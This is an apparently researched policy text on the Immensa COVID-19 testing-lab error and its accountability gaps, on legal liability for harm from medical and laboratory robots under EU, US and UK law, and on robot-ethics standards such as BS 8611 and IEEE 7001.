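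According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), a member of the public first identified the anomalies, about three weeks before the announcement. The Bristol incident was even earlier, and on either account people outside the national centre noticed the problem first.

The centre's advisers thought the lateral flow tests were the likely cause, and on 24 September Test and Trace told local officials to rely on the PCR result. An internal review later attributed much of the delay to the assumption that "it could not possibly be the laboratories or PCR tests". The assumption had some basis, because PCR is more accurate and a larger share of positive lateral flow results are false when few people are infected. Bird (2022), in *Study‐design in pandemics*, recalls that statisticians correctly predicted in March 2021 that PCR would overturn half of the positive results from secondary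 school pupils. By September, however, infection was common, so false positives were a much weaker explanation for the conflicting results.

National figures showed the same pattern. Bird shows that PCR overturned 8.3% of positive home tests in the last week of August and 17.7% in the first week of October. The share fell to 8.1% after the laboratory closed. A modest national rise can hide a very large local one. Bird calculates that if the affected areas supplied a tenth of the tests, a national increase from 8% to 12% would mean an increase from 8% to nearly 50% in those areas. The figures are noisy, and Bird notes that other things were changing too, but a jump to 50% should have led someone to investigate the laboratory.

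Test and Trace already had the data to do so. Each day, its staff emailed every laboratory's share of positive results to a long list of colleagues, but the comments in those emails covered speed and void tests. The team that oversaw laboratories did not routinely attend the incident centre's daily meetings. One team was accountable for quality before a sample reached the laboratory and after the result came out, and another was accountable for what happened inside the laboratory. The investigators could not find a clinician who was accountable for the whole process.

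### Who had to answer

UKHSA names staff error at Immensa as the immediate cause of the false negatives. Immensa had found in an internal review that the threshold was wrong, and the agency's validation team endorsed the finding. The investigators' terms of reference covered the government's management systems and excluded the company's actions. They asked to interview Immensa, but the company sent a written statement instead because of legal proceedings.

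The public therefore knows very little about the error itself, though it knows a good deal about which officials' forms were incomplete. UKHSA has not explained who set the threshold, what training they had, what value they entered, or whether a second person checked it. "Staff error" could describe a technician who typed a wrong number or a manager who approved a bad procedure. Without those details, the phrase may turn junior employees into a moral crumple zone.

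The investigation was not fully independent of the government either. Richard Gleave, a UKHSA director, chaired it, and the other panel members came from the agency, though none had worked on the testing programme. Two outside advisers assisted them, and a non-executive director of the health department oversaw the work.

The panel found failings across several management systems but no single root cause. In Health Business' *Errors at Wolverhampton testing lab led to incorrect reporting*, Gleave said that no single action by Test and Trace could have prevented the error. This is plausible because officials did not operate the equipment. But the panel found that officials could have discovered the error sooner, and most of the harm occurred because it lasted almost six weeks.

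Few consequences are known. The government suspended the contract. GenomeWeb, citing the *Guardian*, reported that UKHSA was considering legal action against Immensa and had refused to release data about its audit. Good Law Project sued the health secretary for failing to supervise private laboratories, and its case page, *False negatives cost lives*, gives no outcome. Companies House's *Company Overview for IMMENSA HEALTH CLINIC LTD* shows that the company has had the same sole director since May 2020. No court ruling, damages payment or professional sanction over the errors is publicly known. Bird suspected in 2022 that worries about legal liability had delayed public accountability.

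The agency explained its part publicly and at length, but it is hard to find anyone who faced consequences except the company, which lost its contract.

### What changed afterwards

From October 2021, new laboratories had to be accredited before they could test for the government. UKHSA (2022) lists further changes. Staff now check laboratory reports daily and compare the share of positive results across the country. The teams that oversee laboratories and investigate incidents work more closely together. Investigators also record why they made each decision and whom they consulted, which they did not do systematically before.

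Two of the panel's 14 recommendations are the most useful for catching a similar fault. Contracts should specify which performance figures trigger a detailed investigation, and the agency should seek an outside opinion on a concern if necessary. The Royal College of Pathologists (2022) also stressed accreditation and suitably qualified leadership.

UKHSA also considers a repeat less likely because it now uses fewer laboratories and demand for tests has fallen, but neither condition would hold once another pandemic began.

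### If software had chosen the threshold

The Immensa error came from a threshold that people set and machines applied. There is no public account of how far the laboratory automated the step from PCR curve to reported result. The investigation report states that thresholds "are set on the laboratory testing equipment", but not whether a scientist looked at the results before release. The laboratory ran about 10,000 tests a day, so one reviewer spending ten seconds on each would have needed about 28 hours to check a day's results. If people did review the results, they either could not see the problem or did not recognise it.

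If a program had instead analysed earlier samples and chosen the same wrong threshold, infected people would have received the same negative results. But an inquiry would have had to ask different questions, starting with who allowed the program to choose the threshold, what data it used and whether anyone had to approve the new value.

A program could also change the threshold repeatedly, and each change would make a trial like the one of 26 August outdated. If many laboratories used the same program, they might all make the same error at the same time. Comparing Immensa with other laboratories worked because the others had not made the same mistake.

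### Checks that would have found it sooner

The quickest check would have been to compare the laboratory's positives with the number expected. UKHSA's later estimate implies about 1,270 positives a day from about 10,000 samples, but on most days the laboratory reported fewer than 100. Test and Trace told the investigators that the share of positives varies with the mix of samples, because people with symptoms test positive more often than routinely tested care home staff. But UKHSA's estimate of 52,000 expected positives allowed for that mix, and somebody could have done the same calculation in the first week of September.

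A second check was to match each person's lateral flow and PCR results and sort the conflicts by laboratory. This analysis finally exposed the false negatives at Immensa. Officials delayed the matching because the data identified patients, a legitimate concern that they could have settled before the emergency.

Public case counts might also have given an early warning. *Early detection of variants of concern via funnel plots* (Milanesi, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) compared how fast the virus seemed to be spreading in each English region, with wider limits for regions that had fewer cases. The South West fell below the lower limit by 9 September, which could have prompted questions but could not have identified the laboratory. However, the researchers ran this test after the event, and their chart also shows an anomaly in late August, before the laboratory had opened for the second contract.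 By 20 September all regions were back within the limits even though the errors continued, because the method detects a change in the trend and not a steady undercount.

Laboratory staff could have included a known weak positive in every run. A weak positive is more likely to fail when the threshold is wrong than a strong one, which may pass even when the threshold is badly wrong. It is not publicly known whether Immensa did this.

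The most important missing record for accountability is a log of every change to the threshold, with the time, the old and new values, the person or program that made the change and the reason. An event recorder in a robot serves a similar purpose. The log would show whether the threshold was already wrong during the August trial. It might also explain why the laboratory reported 18.9% positives on one day in late September and 0.4% soon afterwards, a drop that an unchanging wrong threshold would not easily account for. The samples may have come from different places, or somebody may have changed a setting. The investigators did not address the cause of these spikes because it concerned the actions of Immensa's staff.

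## Legal liability for harm by medical and laboratory robots

UKHSA's investigation explained why officials were slow to notice the errors at Immensa, but it did not provide compensation. Someone harmed by a false negative would have to bring a legal claim to get it. Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, can exist even if nobody is to blame. A patient can usually claim against a careless professional or hospital, the careless person's employer, or the maker of a defective product.

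### Careless staff and their employers

To win a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable professional or hospital would have, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. The patient normally has to show that each point is more likely than not.

With a swab robot, carelessness might mean using it on a patient with a clotting disorder or skipping its maintenance. In laboratory cases, the cause of the harm is often hardest to prove. If a missed infection delays treatment by four days, the patient has to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the harm. Anyone the patient infected also has to show where they caught the virus. UKHSA's estimates suggest that Immensa's errors led to many extra infections, but they do not show which people were infected as a result.

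Courts take working conditions into account. In Mulholland v Medway NHS Foundation Trust (2015), an English judge considered the pressure in a busy emergency department when assessing a nurse's quick decision about a patient. A technologist who has less than a second per sample could expect a similar allowance. The managers who set that pace would have a weaker excuse, because they would have had more time to think.

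In most legal systems, an employer must also pay for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Patients therefore usually sue the hospital, which has more money than the technician. They still have to prove that the technician was negligent and that the act was closely connected with the job.

This rule does not cover a robot's own errors, because a robot is not an employee and cannot be negligent in law. If the technician did everything properly, the patient has to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, maintaining or supervising the robot, or that the robot was defective.

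### How autonomy shifts the claim to the maker

In a product liability claim, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. They generally don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

If a swab goes too deep while a doctor is steering the arm from another room, the patient would probably claim against the doctor's hospital for bad steering. The operator of the Munich robot only confirmed the start and could interrupt, so a claim against the operator would be limited to those acts, and the maker would be responsible for the arm's movement. If a Level 4 robot had also decided that the patient was fit to be swabbed, the maker would have to defend that medical judgement too. The hospital would still have to answer for buying the robot and maintaining it.

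A robot's level of autonomy alone cannot determine who is liable. The da Vinci surgical robot makes no decisions, yet its maker, Intuitive Surgical, has faced claims over what it told hospitals. In Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017), a patient suffered serious complications from the surgeon's first da Vinci operation unsupervised by an experienced colleague. A jury cleared the company, but the Supreme Court of Washington State ordered a new trial because the company had a duty to warn not only the surgeon but also the hospital, which had bought the robot and decided who could use it.

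Proving a defect can be difficult even when a robot visibly fails. In Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital, a da Vinci surgical robot displayed error messages during a prostate operation in 2005, and the surgical team finished without it. The patient sued the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, over lasting injuries. He lost in 2009 because he had no expert evidence that the robot was defective or that a defect had caused his injuries.

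### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes such claims easier. It applies to products that makers put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, so two identical robots in the same ward could be under different laws for years.

The directive covers software, whether or not it comes inside a machine. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), developers of AI systems count as manufacturers under one of the directive's recitals. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect a university that published scripts for a liquid handler.

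The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A private laboratory that writes its own program for releasing results could therefore be liable as the program's manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies someone else's robot and puts it into service also counts as its manufacturer.

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch complained in 2021 that safety law dealt with the risks present when a device entered the market, although machines that learn can change afterwards. The new directive partly addresses this problem in liability law. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A maker can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect was caused by software or a missing safety update within the maker's control.

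The 2020 fault in Thermo Fisher's TaqPath test shows how courts might assess a defect under these rules. The company replaced software that could report a badly prepared sample as negative. The better version would not by itself prove the old one defective, but a court would have to take the company's safety notice into account. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a disinfection robot, a court must also consider whether it failed to prevent that harm. A robot that left the back of a bed rail contaminated might therefore be defective even if it had not burned anyone.

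The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover a false positive that only costs a healthy person a week's wages. But if the false positive puts that person in a ward where they catch the virus, they can claim for the illness and the resulting loss of earnings.

A maker can also avoid liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may remove this defence under certain conditions. The defence may give makers of learning software only limited protection. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), an English court rejected the same defence under the old directive because the blood services knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, even though they could not tell which bags. By the same reasoning, a maker who knows that a neural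 network misreads some PCR curves could not avoid liability by arguing that nobody could predict which ones.

### Getting hold of the evidence

A patient who sues over a swab robot rarely has its force readings or maintenance records. Under the European Union's new directive, a patient who presents a plausible case can get a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present complicated data in an understandable form.

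The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during normal or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, once the patient shows that it is likely. The maker can rebut these presumptions.

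Mr Mracek would probably have had a better chance under these rules, because a robot that shows error messages during an operation may have an obvious malfunction. He would still have had to link the malfunction to his injuries, though the court could have presumed that link if the injuries were typical of the defect.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed similar help for people suing over negligence. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national law still governs evidence in a negligence claim against a hospital. Patients may now prefer to sue the maker even when the hospital made the worse mistake, because evidence will be easier to get in that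 claim.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act does not provide compensation for patients, but a manufacturer that breaks the Act's safety rules may face a presumption that its product is defective. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), adopted in July, postpones these rules for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) confirms that the new date applies to medical devices and diagnostic tests.

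The duties apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, although makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore buy a robot in July 2028 and run it for years without these duties applying. Until they apply, a patient who wants a presumption of defect will have to rely on other safety rules, mainly the EU's existing law on medical devices.

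The rules may change again under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise both the device laws and the AI Act's list of products. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the changes would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026.

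### Ordinary claims in the United States

In the United States, how a device reached the market affects whether a patient can sue its maker. The Supreme Court ruled in Medtronic v. Lohr (1996) that the FDA's ordinary clearance did not block state-law claims over a device's design, because in clearing a device the FDA mainly checks that it is similar to an existing one. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Court ruled that the stricter approval for high-risk devices blocks most such claims, because the FDA has examined the particular design and a state jury may not in effect demand a different one. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes a matching duty.

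The FDA treats today's surgical robots as moderate-risk devices, so their makers are mostly open to lawsuits. If more autonomous robots had to pass the FDA's stricter approval process, their makers would gain protection from lawsuits just as the robots took over more decisions from doctors. A patient might then be unable to win a lawsuit against either the doctor or the maker, so lawmakers would have to decide whether they wanted makers to have that protection.

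Laboratories have separate duties under federal rules based on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The laboratory director is responsible for the laboratory's overall operation, including accurate reporting, competent staff and quality control. Directors can delegate tasks, but they remain responsible for making sure the tasks are done properly. A laboratory that finds an error in a reported result must promptly tell whoever ordered the test and issue a corrected report.

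These duties apply whether a scientist or a program released the result. If regulators revoke a laboratory's certificate, they can also bar its owner and director from running any laboratory for two years. A patient suing for negligence can cite a breach of CLIA as evidence of carelessness, although CLIA itself does not provide for compensation.

### Immunity in an emergency

In a US emergency, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 can block all of these compensation claims. It lets the health secretary issue a declaration protecting people who make, distribute or use medical products to counter a health threat. Patients generally cannot sue them for damages over the use of a covered product (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The declaration for COVID-19 took effect on 4 February 2020.

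HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) sets out the current terms, which cover any diagnostic test or other device used to diagnose, prevent or treat COVID-19 or to limit its harm, along with devices used to administer such products and their components. The product must also meet the Act's definition, which generally requires FDA clearance, approval, emergency authorisation or permission for a trial. A swab robot with emergency authorisation would very probably qualify, as would the three faulty tests from Thermo Fisher, Roche and Abbott. The case would be weaker for a test that the FDA tolerated without reviewing, or for a meal-delivery cart.

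The immunity protects manufacturers, distributors, the people who plan and run programmes, health professionals who may prescribe or administer the products, and all their employees. It can also cover decisions about who gets a scarce product. A hospital that let software allocate ventilators during a shortage might therefore be immune from claims by patients who did not get one, particularly if it followed a health authority's instructions.

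The only exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. The Act defines this as intentionally acting for a wrongful purpose, knowing there is no justification, and disregarding an obvious risk so great that harm will very probably outweigh any benefit. A patient must prove it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary claim. A maker who skipped a test to save a week would probably be careless or reckless rather than guilty of wilful misconduct.

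The PREP Act's liability immunity for COVID-19 has outlasted the public health emergency and runs until 31 December 2029, a full term of almost ten years. *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported in July that the immunity had survived the decision to end emergency authorisations. Tests and devices that have passed the FDA's ordinary review keep their protection until 2029. Those with only an emergency authorisation will probably lose theirs when the authorisations end in December 2026, unless a federal contract covers them.

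The immunity blocks claims for loss but does not prevent regulation. A director who ignores a faulty test still risks federal action against the laboratory's certificate under CLIA.

### What the compensation fund has paid

Injured people can instead apply to a federal fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. The fund pays death benefits, some lost income, and medical costs that nobody else covers, but nothing for pain and suffering. GAO explains that people must file within a year of using the product and show that it directly caused a death or serious physical injury.

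HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these figures for COVID-19 claims up to 1 June 2026:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Waiting for a decision | 6,745 |
| Decided | 7,407 |
| Found eligible | 109 |
| Paid so far | 60 |
| Denied for missing medical records | 2,944 |
| Denied for missing the deadline | 2,633 |
| Denied for lack of proof or a covered injury | 1,457 |
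| Denied because no covered product was involved or named | 264 |

The fund has found about 1.5% of decided claims eligible. HRSA lists payments claim by claim and does not publish a total with these figures. Some people blame a product for an illness it didn't cause, so the low rate doesn't prove that the fund rejects good claims. But only 1,566 of the decisions depended on medical proof or the kind of injury, and the fund found 7% of those claims eligible. It rejected most of the rest because of missing records or late filing, so nobody knows how many of them had merit.

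The one-year limit is particularly harsh for laboratory errors, because a patient may not know that a result was wrong. Users of Abbott's Alinity learned in September 2021 that positive results since June might be false. Someone who became seriously ill because of a false result in June would already have lost about three months of that year. The EU's new directive allows three years from the day the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, normally with an outer limit of ten years.

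Nearly four-fifths of the COVID-19 claims concern vaccines. The other 3,097 include claims about all other products and claims in which the product was unclear, so the fund's record on claims about robots is unknown.

### Is the immunity worth it?

The main argument for immunity is that companies and hospitals may refuse to use new products in an emergency if liability for a single fault could ruin them. HHS issued the declaration partly to encourage companies to develop and supply such products. When two senators proposed ending a similar immunity for routine vaccines, public health experts warned that production could fall sharply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield* (2026).

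This argument for immunity is weaker for most robots, because most of those used in the pandemic were existing machines doing their usual jobs. Many of their makers already sold them under ordinary liability. Immunity probably matters more for a new swab robot or a test developed in a few weeks, whose risks insurers cannot estimate.

The usual objection to immunity is that it makes injured patients bear the losses from a policy that protects everyone else. Immunity also weakens the incentive to take care, and it excuses mistakes unrelated to haste, such as skipped maintenance. Patients who cannot sue also cannot get a court to order the maker to hand over evidence, so a swab robot's record of the force it applied might never leave the company.

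Shorter and narrower immunity would reduce these drawbacks. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s May 2026 declaration for a rare hantavirus, for example, covered one drug and ended on 18 July, according to The New American's *Kennedy’s Hantavirus PREP Act Declaration Reopens Emergency Powers Debate* (2026). Congress could also extend the fund's deadline and require the fund to help claimants obtain records. Immunity is much easier to defend if injured people get compensation, and the fund's record so far is poor.

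### Britain's approach

Britain did not give hospitals immunity from negligence claims during the pandemic. Patients could still sue, though they had to prove negligence. The Coronavirus Act 2020 let the government cover clinical negligence claims in England and Wales that arose from pandemic work and were not already covered.

Britain still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive, to defective products. The Act makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness, but it does not clearly cover software supplied on its own and lacks the new European presumptions. At Immensa, staff set the wrong threshold, so a claim would probably have to allege negligence by the laboratory rather than a defect in its equipment.

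### A nosebleed during an emergency

Suppose that in 2028 a swab robot presses too hard because of a drifting force sensor, and the patient spends a night in hospital with a nosebleed. The hospital bought the robot in 2027. In the American version, the health secretary has issued a PREP Act declaration for the new disease, and the FDA has given the robot an emergency authorisation. The party likely to pay depends on what caused the drift:

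| Cause | European Union | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker knew that the sensors drifted but issued no update | Maker | Compensation fund | Maker |
| The hospital skipped a service | Hospital | Compensation fund | Hospital |
| Nobody could have discovered the flaw | Nobody, unless the country has removed the maker's defence | Compensation fund | Nobody |

A nosebleed does not prove that the robot was defective, because swabs taken by hand can also cause nosebleeds. The European patient could first ask the court to order the maker to disclose the robot's force log. If the maker refused, the court would presume a defect. If a technician was slow to press the stop pedal, that would not reduce what the maker owed the patient, though national law might let the maker recover some of the money from the hospital. A public insurer that had paid for the night in hospital might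 also be able to recover that cost from the maker.

An emergency would not exempt the maker from liability. Under the new directive, member states must not let national law exclude or limit a maker's liability to an injured person. A member state that wanted to copy the American immunity for makers would have to get EU law changed first.

The American patient would have to apply to the fund within a year. An injury that required a night in hospital would probably count as serious, but the patient would need strong medical evidence that the robot had caused it, perhaps without seeing the force log. If health insurance had paid the hospital, the fund might owe only some lost wages. If the patient missed the deadline or could not supply the records, nobody would pay.

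The fund's one advantage over European law is that the patient does not have to prove a defect or negligence. If nobody could have discovered the flaw, an American with good evidence might receive something from the fund, while a European with the same injury would receive nothing from the maker. Without the emergency declaration, the American could sue the maker or the hospital in the first two cases, but would have to prove the defect or negligence, much as Mr Mracek tried to.

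## What robot-ethics standards say about autonomy and accountability

Liability law mostly applies after a patient has been harmed. Standards bodies try to prevent the harm by specifying how people should design, test and use a machine. Since 2016, some of their standards have also covered problems that ordinary safety standards leave out, such as deception, loss of privacy and confusion about who is responsible.

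### Guidance and requirements

The British Standards Institution (BSI) defines a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Winfield and Studley (2023) distinguish five types of standard in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*. A specification lists requirements, a test method describes how to measure something, and a practice gives instructions for a procedure. A guideline offers information and options, and a definition fixes vocabulary.

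An independent body can certify that a maker conforms to a specification, test method or practice, but not to a guideline, because a guideline doesn't require any particular course of action.

Even a requirement in a standard is voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. A contract helps only if someone enforces it. Test and Trace required accreditation in its contracts with Immensa, then chose not to apply those clauses.

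### BS 8611 and its ethical hazards

BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design and use of robots. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, the roboticist Alan Winfield calls it almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. Engineers, safety experts and scientists developed it with ethicists and philosophers, according to BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*.

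The guide applies the methods of safety engineering to ethics. Winfield and Winkle (2020) explain its terms in *RoboTed*. An ethical harm is damage to people's psychological well-being, to society or to the environment. An ethical hazard is something that could cause such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability of that harm, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

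The 2016 edition listed 20 hazards in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, loss of privacy, addiction to a robot and loss of jobs. For each hazard, the guide suggests ways to reduce the risk and to check that the remedy works. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), a trade article that covers the guide clause by clause, reproduces the entry for a robot that wrongly trusts a human. A swab robot that obeyed anyone who stepped on its pedal would have this problem. The guide's remedy is to give the robot a model of appropriate human control and design it to reach a safe state.

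Three of the guide's recommendations bear on autonomy:

- A robot's ethical risk should generally be no higher than that of a person doing the same thing.
- Designers should make ethical risks as low as reasonably practicable.
- Robots that learn can start out identical and come to behave differently, so designers and operators should be able to identify the changes in each one.

The comparison with a person is hard to apply. The Taiwanese swab robot's samples contained less human material than manual ones, which may mean more missed infections, but the robot kept staff away from patients' breath. A hospital would have to decide how to weigh these risks.

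*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) summarises the guide as recommending that people clearly define who is responsible for a robot's actions and their outcomes. This recommendation does not specify whether that should be the maker, the hospital or the technician.

According to its 2016 foreword, BS 8611 gives guidance and should not be quoted as a specification or a code of practice, so nobody can properly advertise a robot as "BS 8611-compliant". A hospital can still ask a supplier for its ethical risk assessment and judge the quality of that assessment.

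### The current edition

BSI published the first edition on 30 April 2016 and withdrew it on 27 March 2023, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). A second edition came out the same day, and DIN's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), the German catalogue entry, lists it as current. The revision updated the table of hazards and the clauses on ethical guidelines and on checking that a robot meets its ethical aims, according to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023). A copy costs £232, which will discourage patients who want to know what a hospital should have considered.

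The new edition of BS 8611, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices*, still covers medical robots, and its scope clause names designers and managers as the main readers. That seems right, because a technician beside a swab robot can't change its force limit or how many robots they have to watch. When BSI proposed the revision, it warned in *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* that the suggested remedies might not be enough in every situation.

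In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) used the new edition's hazards to assess Ari, a human-shaped robot that helps people at home. They matched it to hazards including loss of human control, inappropriate trust, lack of informed consent and dehumanisation. They also found two hazards that the guide lacked, including "erosion of confidence", which occurs when a robot's prompts make people doubt their own feelings. Similarly, a laboratory scientist may abandon a correct reading because the software gives a different one.

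BS 8611 remains a national guide. The 2017 trade article described it as a possible future international standard, but ISO had not adopted it when *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* was published in 2020.

### The Principles of Robotics

BS 8611 drew on five earlier rules. In September 2010, two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to discuss robots, and the group wrote the rules. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) reprints them. They are addressed to the people who design, sell and use robots, whereas Isaac Asimov's fictional laws were addressed to the robots.

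The second rule begins, "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The fifth is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Boden and colleagues suggest a register like Britain's for car keepers, or a searchable online licence that names the maker and the person who acquired the robot. Several people could still share liability, but an injured person would know whom to contact first. Such a register might be even more useful for laboratory software than for bedside robots, because patients seldom know which program analysed their test.

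Boden and colleagues write that if a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". This is too strong, because a robot can cause harm even when everyone took reasonable care. The rule works better if it identifies who must answer for the damage rather than who is at fault.

Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, warns that if only humans can be responsible, each robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is not. When a robot takes a swab instead of a nurse, the hospital has to give somebody else the duty to explain and apologise, which the nurse could have done. Sharkey, in *Can robots be responsible moral agents?*, commends the rule for making humans accept responsibility but thinks it raises further legal and moral questions.

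The five rules set no limit on how much a robot may decide. Their commentary allows for robots that learn, and lists off-switches as one way for designers to respect people's rights. The only exception in the rules allows robots to be designed as weapons for national security, so there is none for a health emergency.

Other proposals come closer to setting a limit. *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America* (Langman, Capicotto and colleagues, 2021) describes three laws by Robin Murphy, who later led the surveys of pandemic robots, and David Woods. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and its human partners together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. That would be hard to reconcile with emergency authorisations based on reduced evidence. Under a separate set of "New Laws" from 2020, robots should complement professionals,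 not replace them. Read strictly, this would rule out software that releases negative results by itself, even when no scientist is free to read them.

### UNESCO, the IEEE and ISO

COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, adopted a report on robotics in September 2017, according to British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics*. SGR, a British organisation of scientists, says the commission distinguished deterministic robots, whose actions people can predict from their algorithms, from cognitive robots, which can learn from experience or human teachers.

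This distinction helps with accountability because the people who approve a deterministic machine can know more about what they are approving. It does not fit some medical software well, such as a neural network that no longer learns but whose answers people still cannot fully predict. COMEST is an advisory body, so its report does not bind hospitals or manufacturers.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body, began a programme on the ethics of autonomous systems in April 2016. Four of the resulting projects are relevant here:

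- IEEE 7000 (2021) is a model process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system.
- IEEE 7001 (2021) covers transparency, meaning that people can find out why a system did what it did.
- IEEE 7007 (2021) is an ontology, a formal set of terms and the relations between them, for robots designed with ethics in mind.
- IEEE 7009 concerns fail-safe design, which aims to keep a system safe when something breaks. It was not yet among the six published standards that Winfield and Studley listed in 2023.

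IEEE 7001 is the most important of these standards for accountability. In 2019, while the standard was still being drafted, Winfield, who chaired its working group, said it would set measurable levels of transparency for five groups: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. These groups need different information. For example, a patient needs a short explanation of why the robot stopped halfway, while an investigator needs the force readings from the seconds before it stopped. Winfield acknowledged that full transparency might be very hard for neural networks and for systems that keep learning.

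ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, treats a robot's incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, but its 2014 edition excludes medical robots. A second edition, which had reached its final draft by June 2026, extends to professional and commercial service robots but still excludes medical applications (ISO, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*). The new standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, also excludes medical and healthcare robots (ISO, 2025).

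A cart that carries meals through a hospital might therefore come under the new ISO 13482, while a robot that takes swabs would not. Makers of medical robots have to look to medical device standards instead, including the technical report IEC TR 60601-4-1 on degrees of autonomy.

### An ethical risk assessment for a swab robot

Winfield and Winkle show how to assess ethical risks with RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear that talks to children, recognises their faces and lets parents listen in. For each hazard they describe the risk, rate its likelihood as high, medium or low, and suggest a remedy. The assessment led them to new functions, such as one in which the bear "needs to sleep" to limit playing time. They also thought the designers should remove the child-minding function, because parents were very likely to rely on it too much.

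Their tables do not name the person who must carry out each remedy. Accountability depends on that, so the assessment below for a swab robot like Munich's or Taiwan's names that person. The likelihoods are rough judgements, informed where possible by the small swab trials.

| Hazard | Harm | Likelihood | Mitigation | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The force sensor drifts | Nosebleed or other injury | Low | Independent force limit; check before each shift | Maker fits the limit; hospital engineer does the check |
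| The swab collects too little material | Missed infection | Medium | Measure a human gene in every sample; repeat weak swabs | Laboratory director |
| Patients assume the robot has checked that a swab is safe for them | Someone with a clotting disorder says nothing and bleeds | Medium | Ask every patient before the robot starts | Nurse in charge |
| One operator watches several robots | Nobody stops a robot in time | High | One robot per operator until trials support more | Ward manager |
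| Patients feel they cannot refuse the robot | Distress and loss of trust | Medium | Offer a nurse or a self-swab | Hospital manager |
| The robot stores scans of faces | Loss of privacy | Medium | Delete each scan after the swab | Data protection officer |
| The robot keeps no log | Nobody can explain an injury | High | Build in an event recorder | Maker, if the hospital makes it a condition of purchase |
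| Nobody has agreed who answers for the robot | The patient gets no explanation and the technician takes the blame | Medium | Name a responsible person on the robot | Medical director |
| Each patient needs a disposable fitting | Waste | High | Use less material, or material that staff can safely recycle | Maker |

The fourth hazard is the closest to RoboTed's child-minding function. The Munich team hoped that one worker could eventually run five stations. A hospital should refuse that arrangement until someone has tested whether the worker can stop the right robot in time.

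A hospital should rank these hazards by severity as well as likelihood, because an injury from a drifting sensor is unlikely but could be serious, whereas waste is certain but hurts no patient directly. It should also consider hazards outside normal operation. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of 25 severe accidents with industrial robots and similar machines in Finland, only about 20% of which happened during undisturbed automatic runs. Many happened while someone was dealing with a fault, so the assessment of a swab robot should cover the technician who frees a stuck arm.

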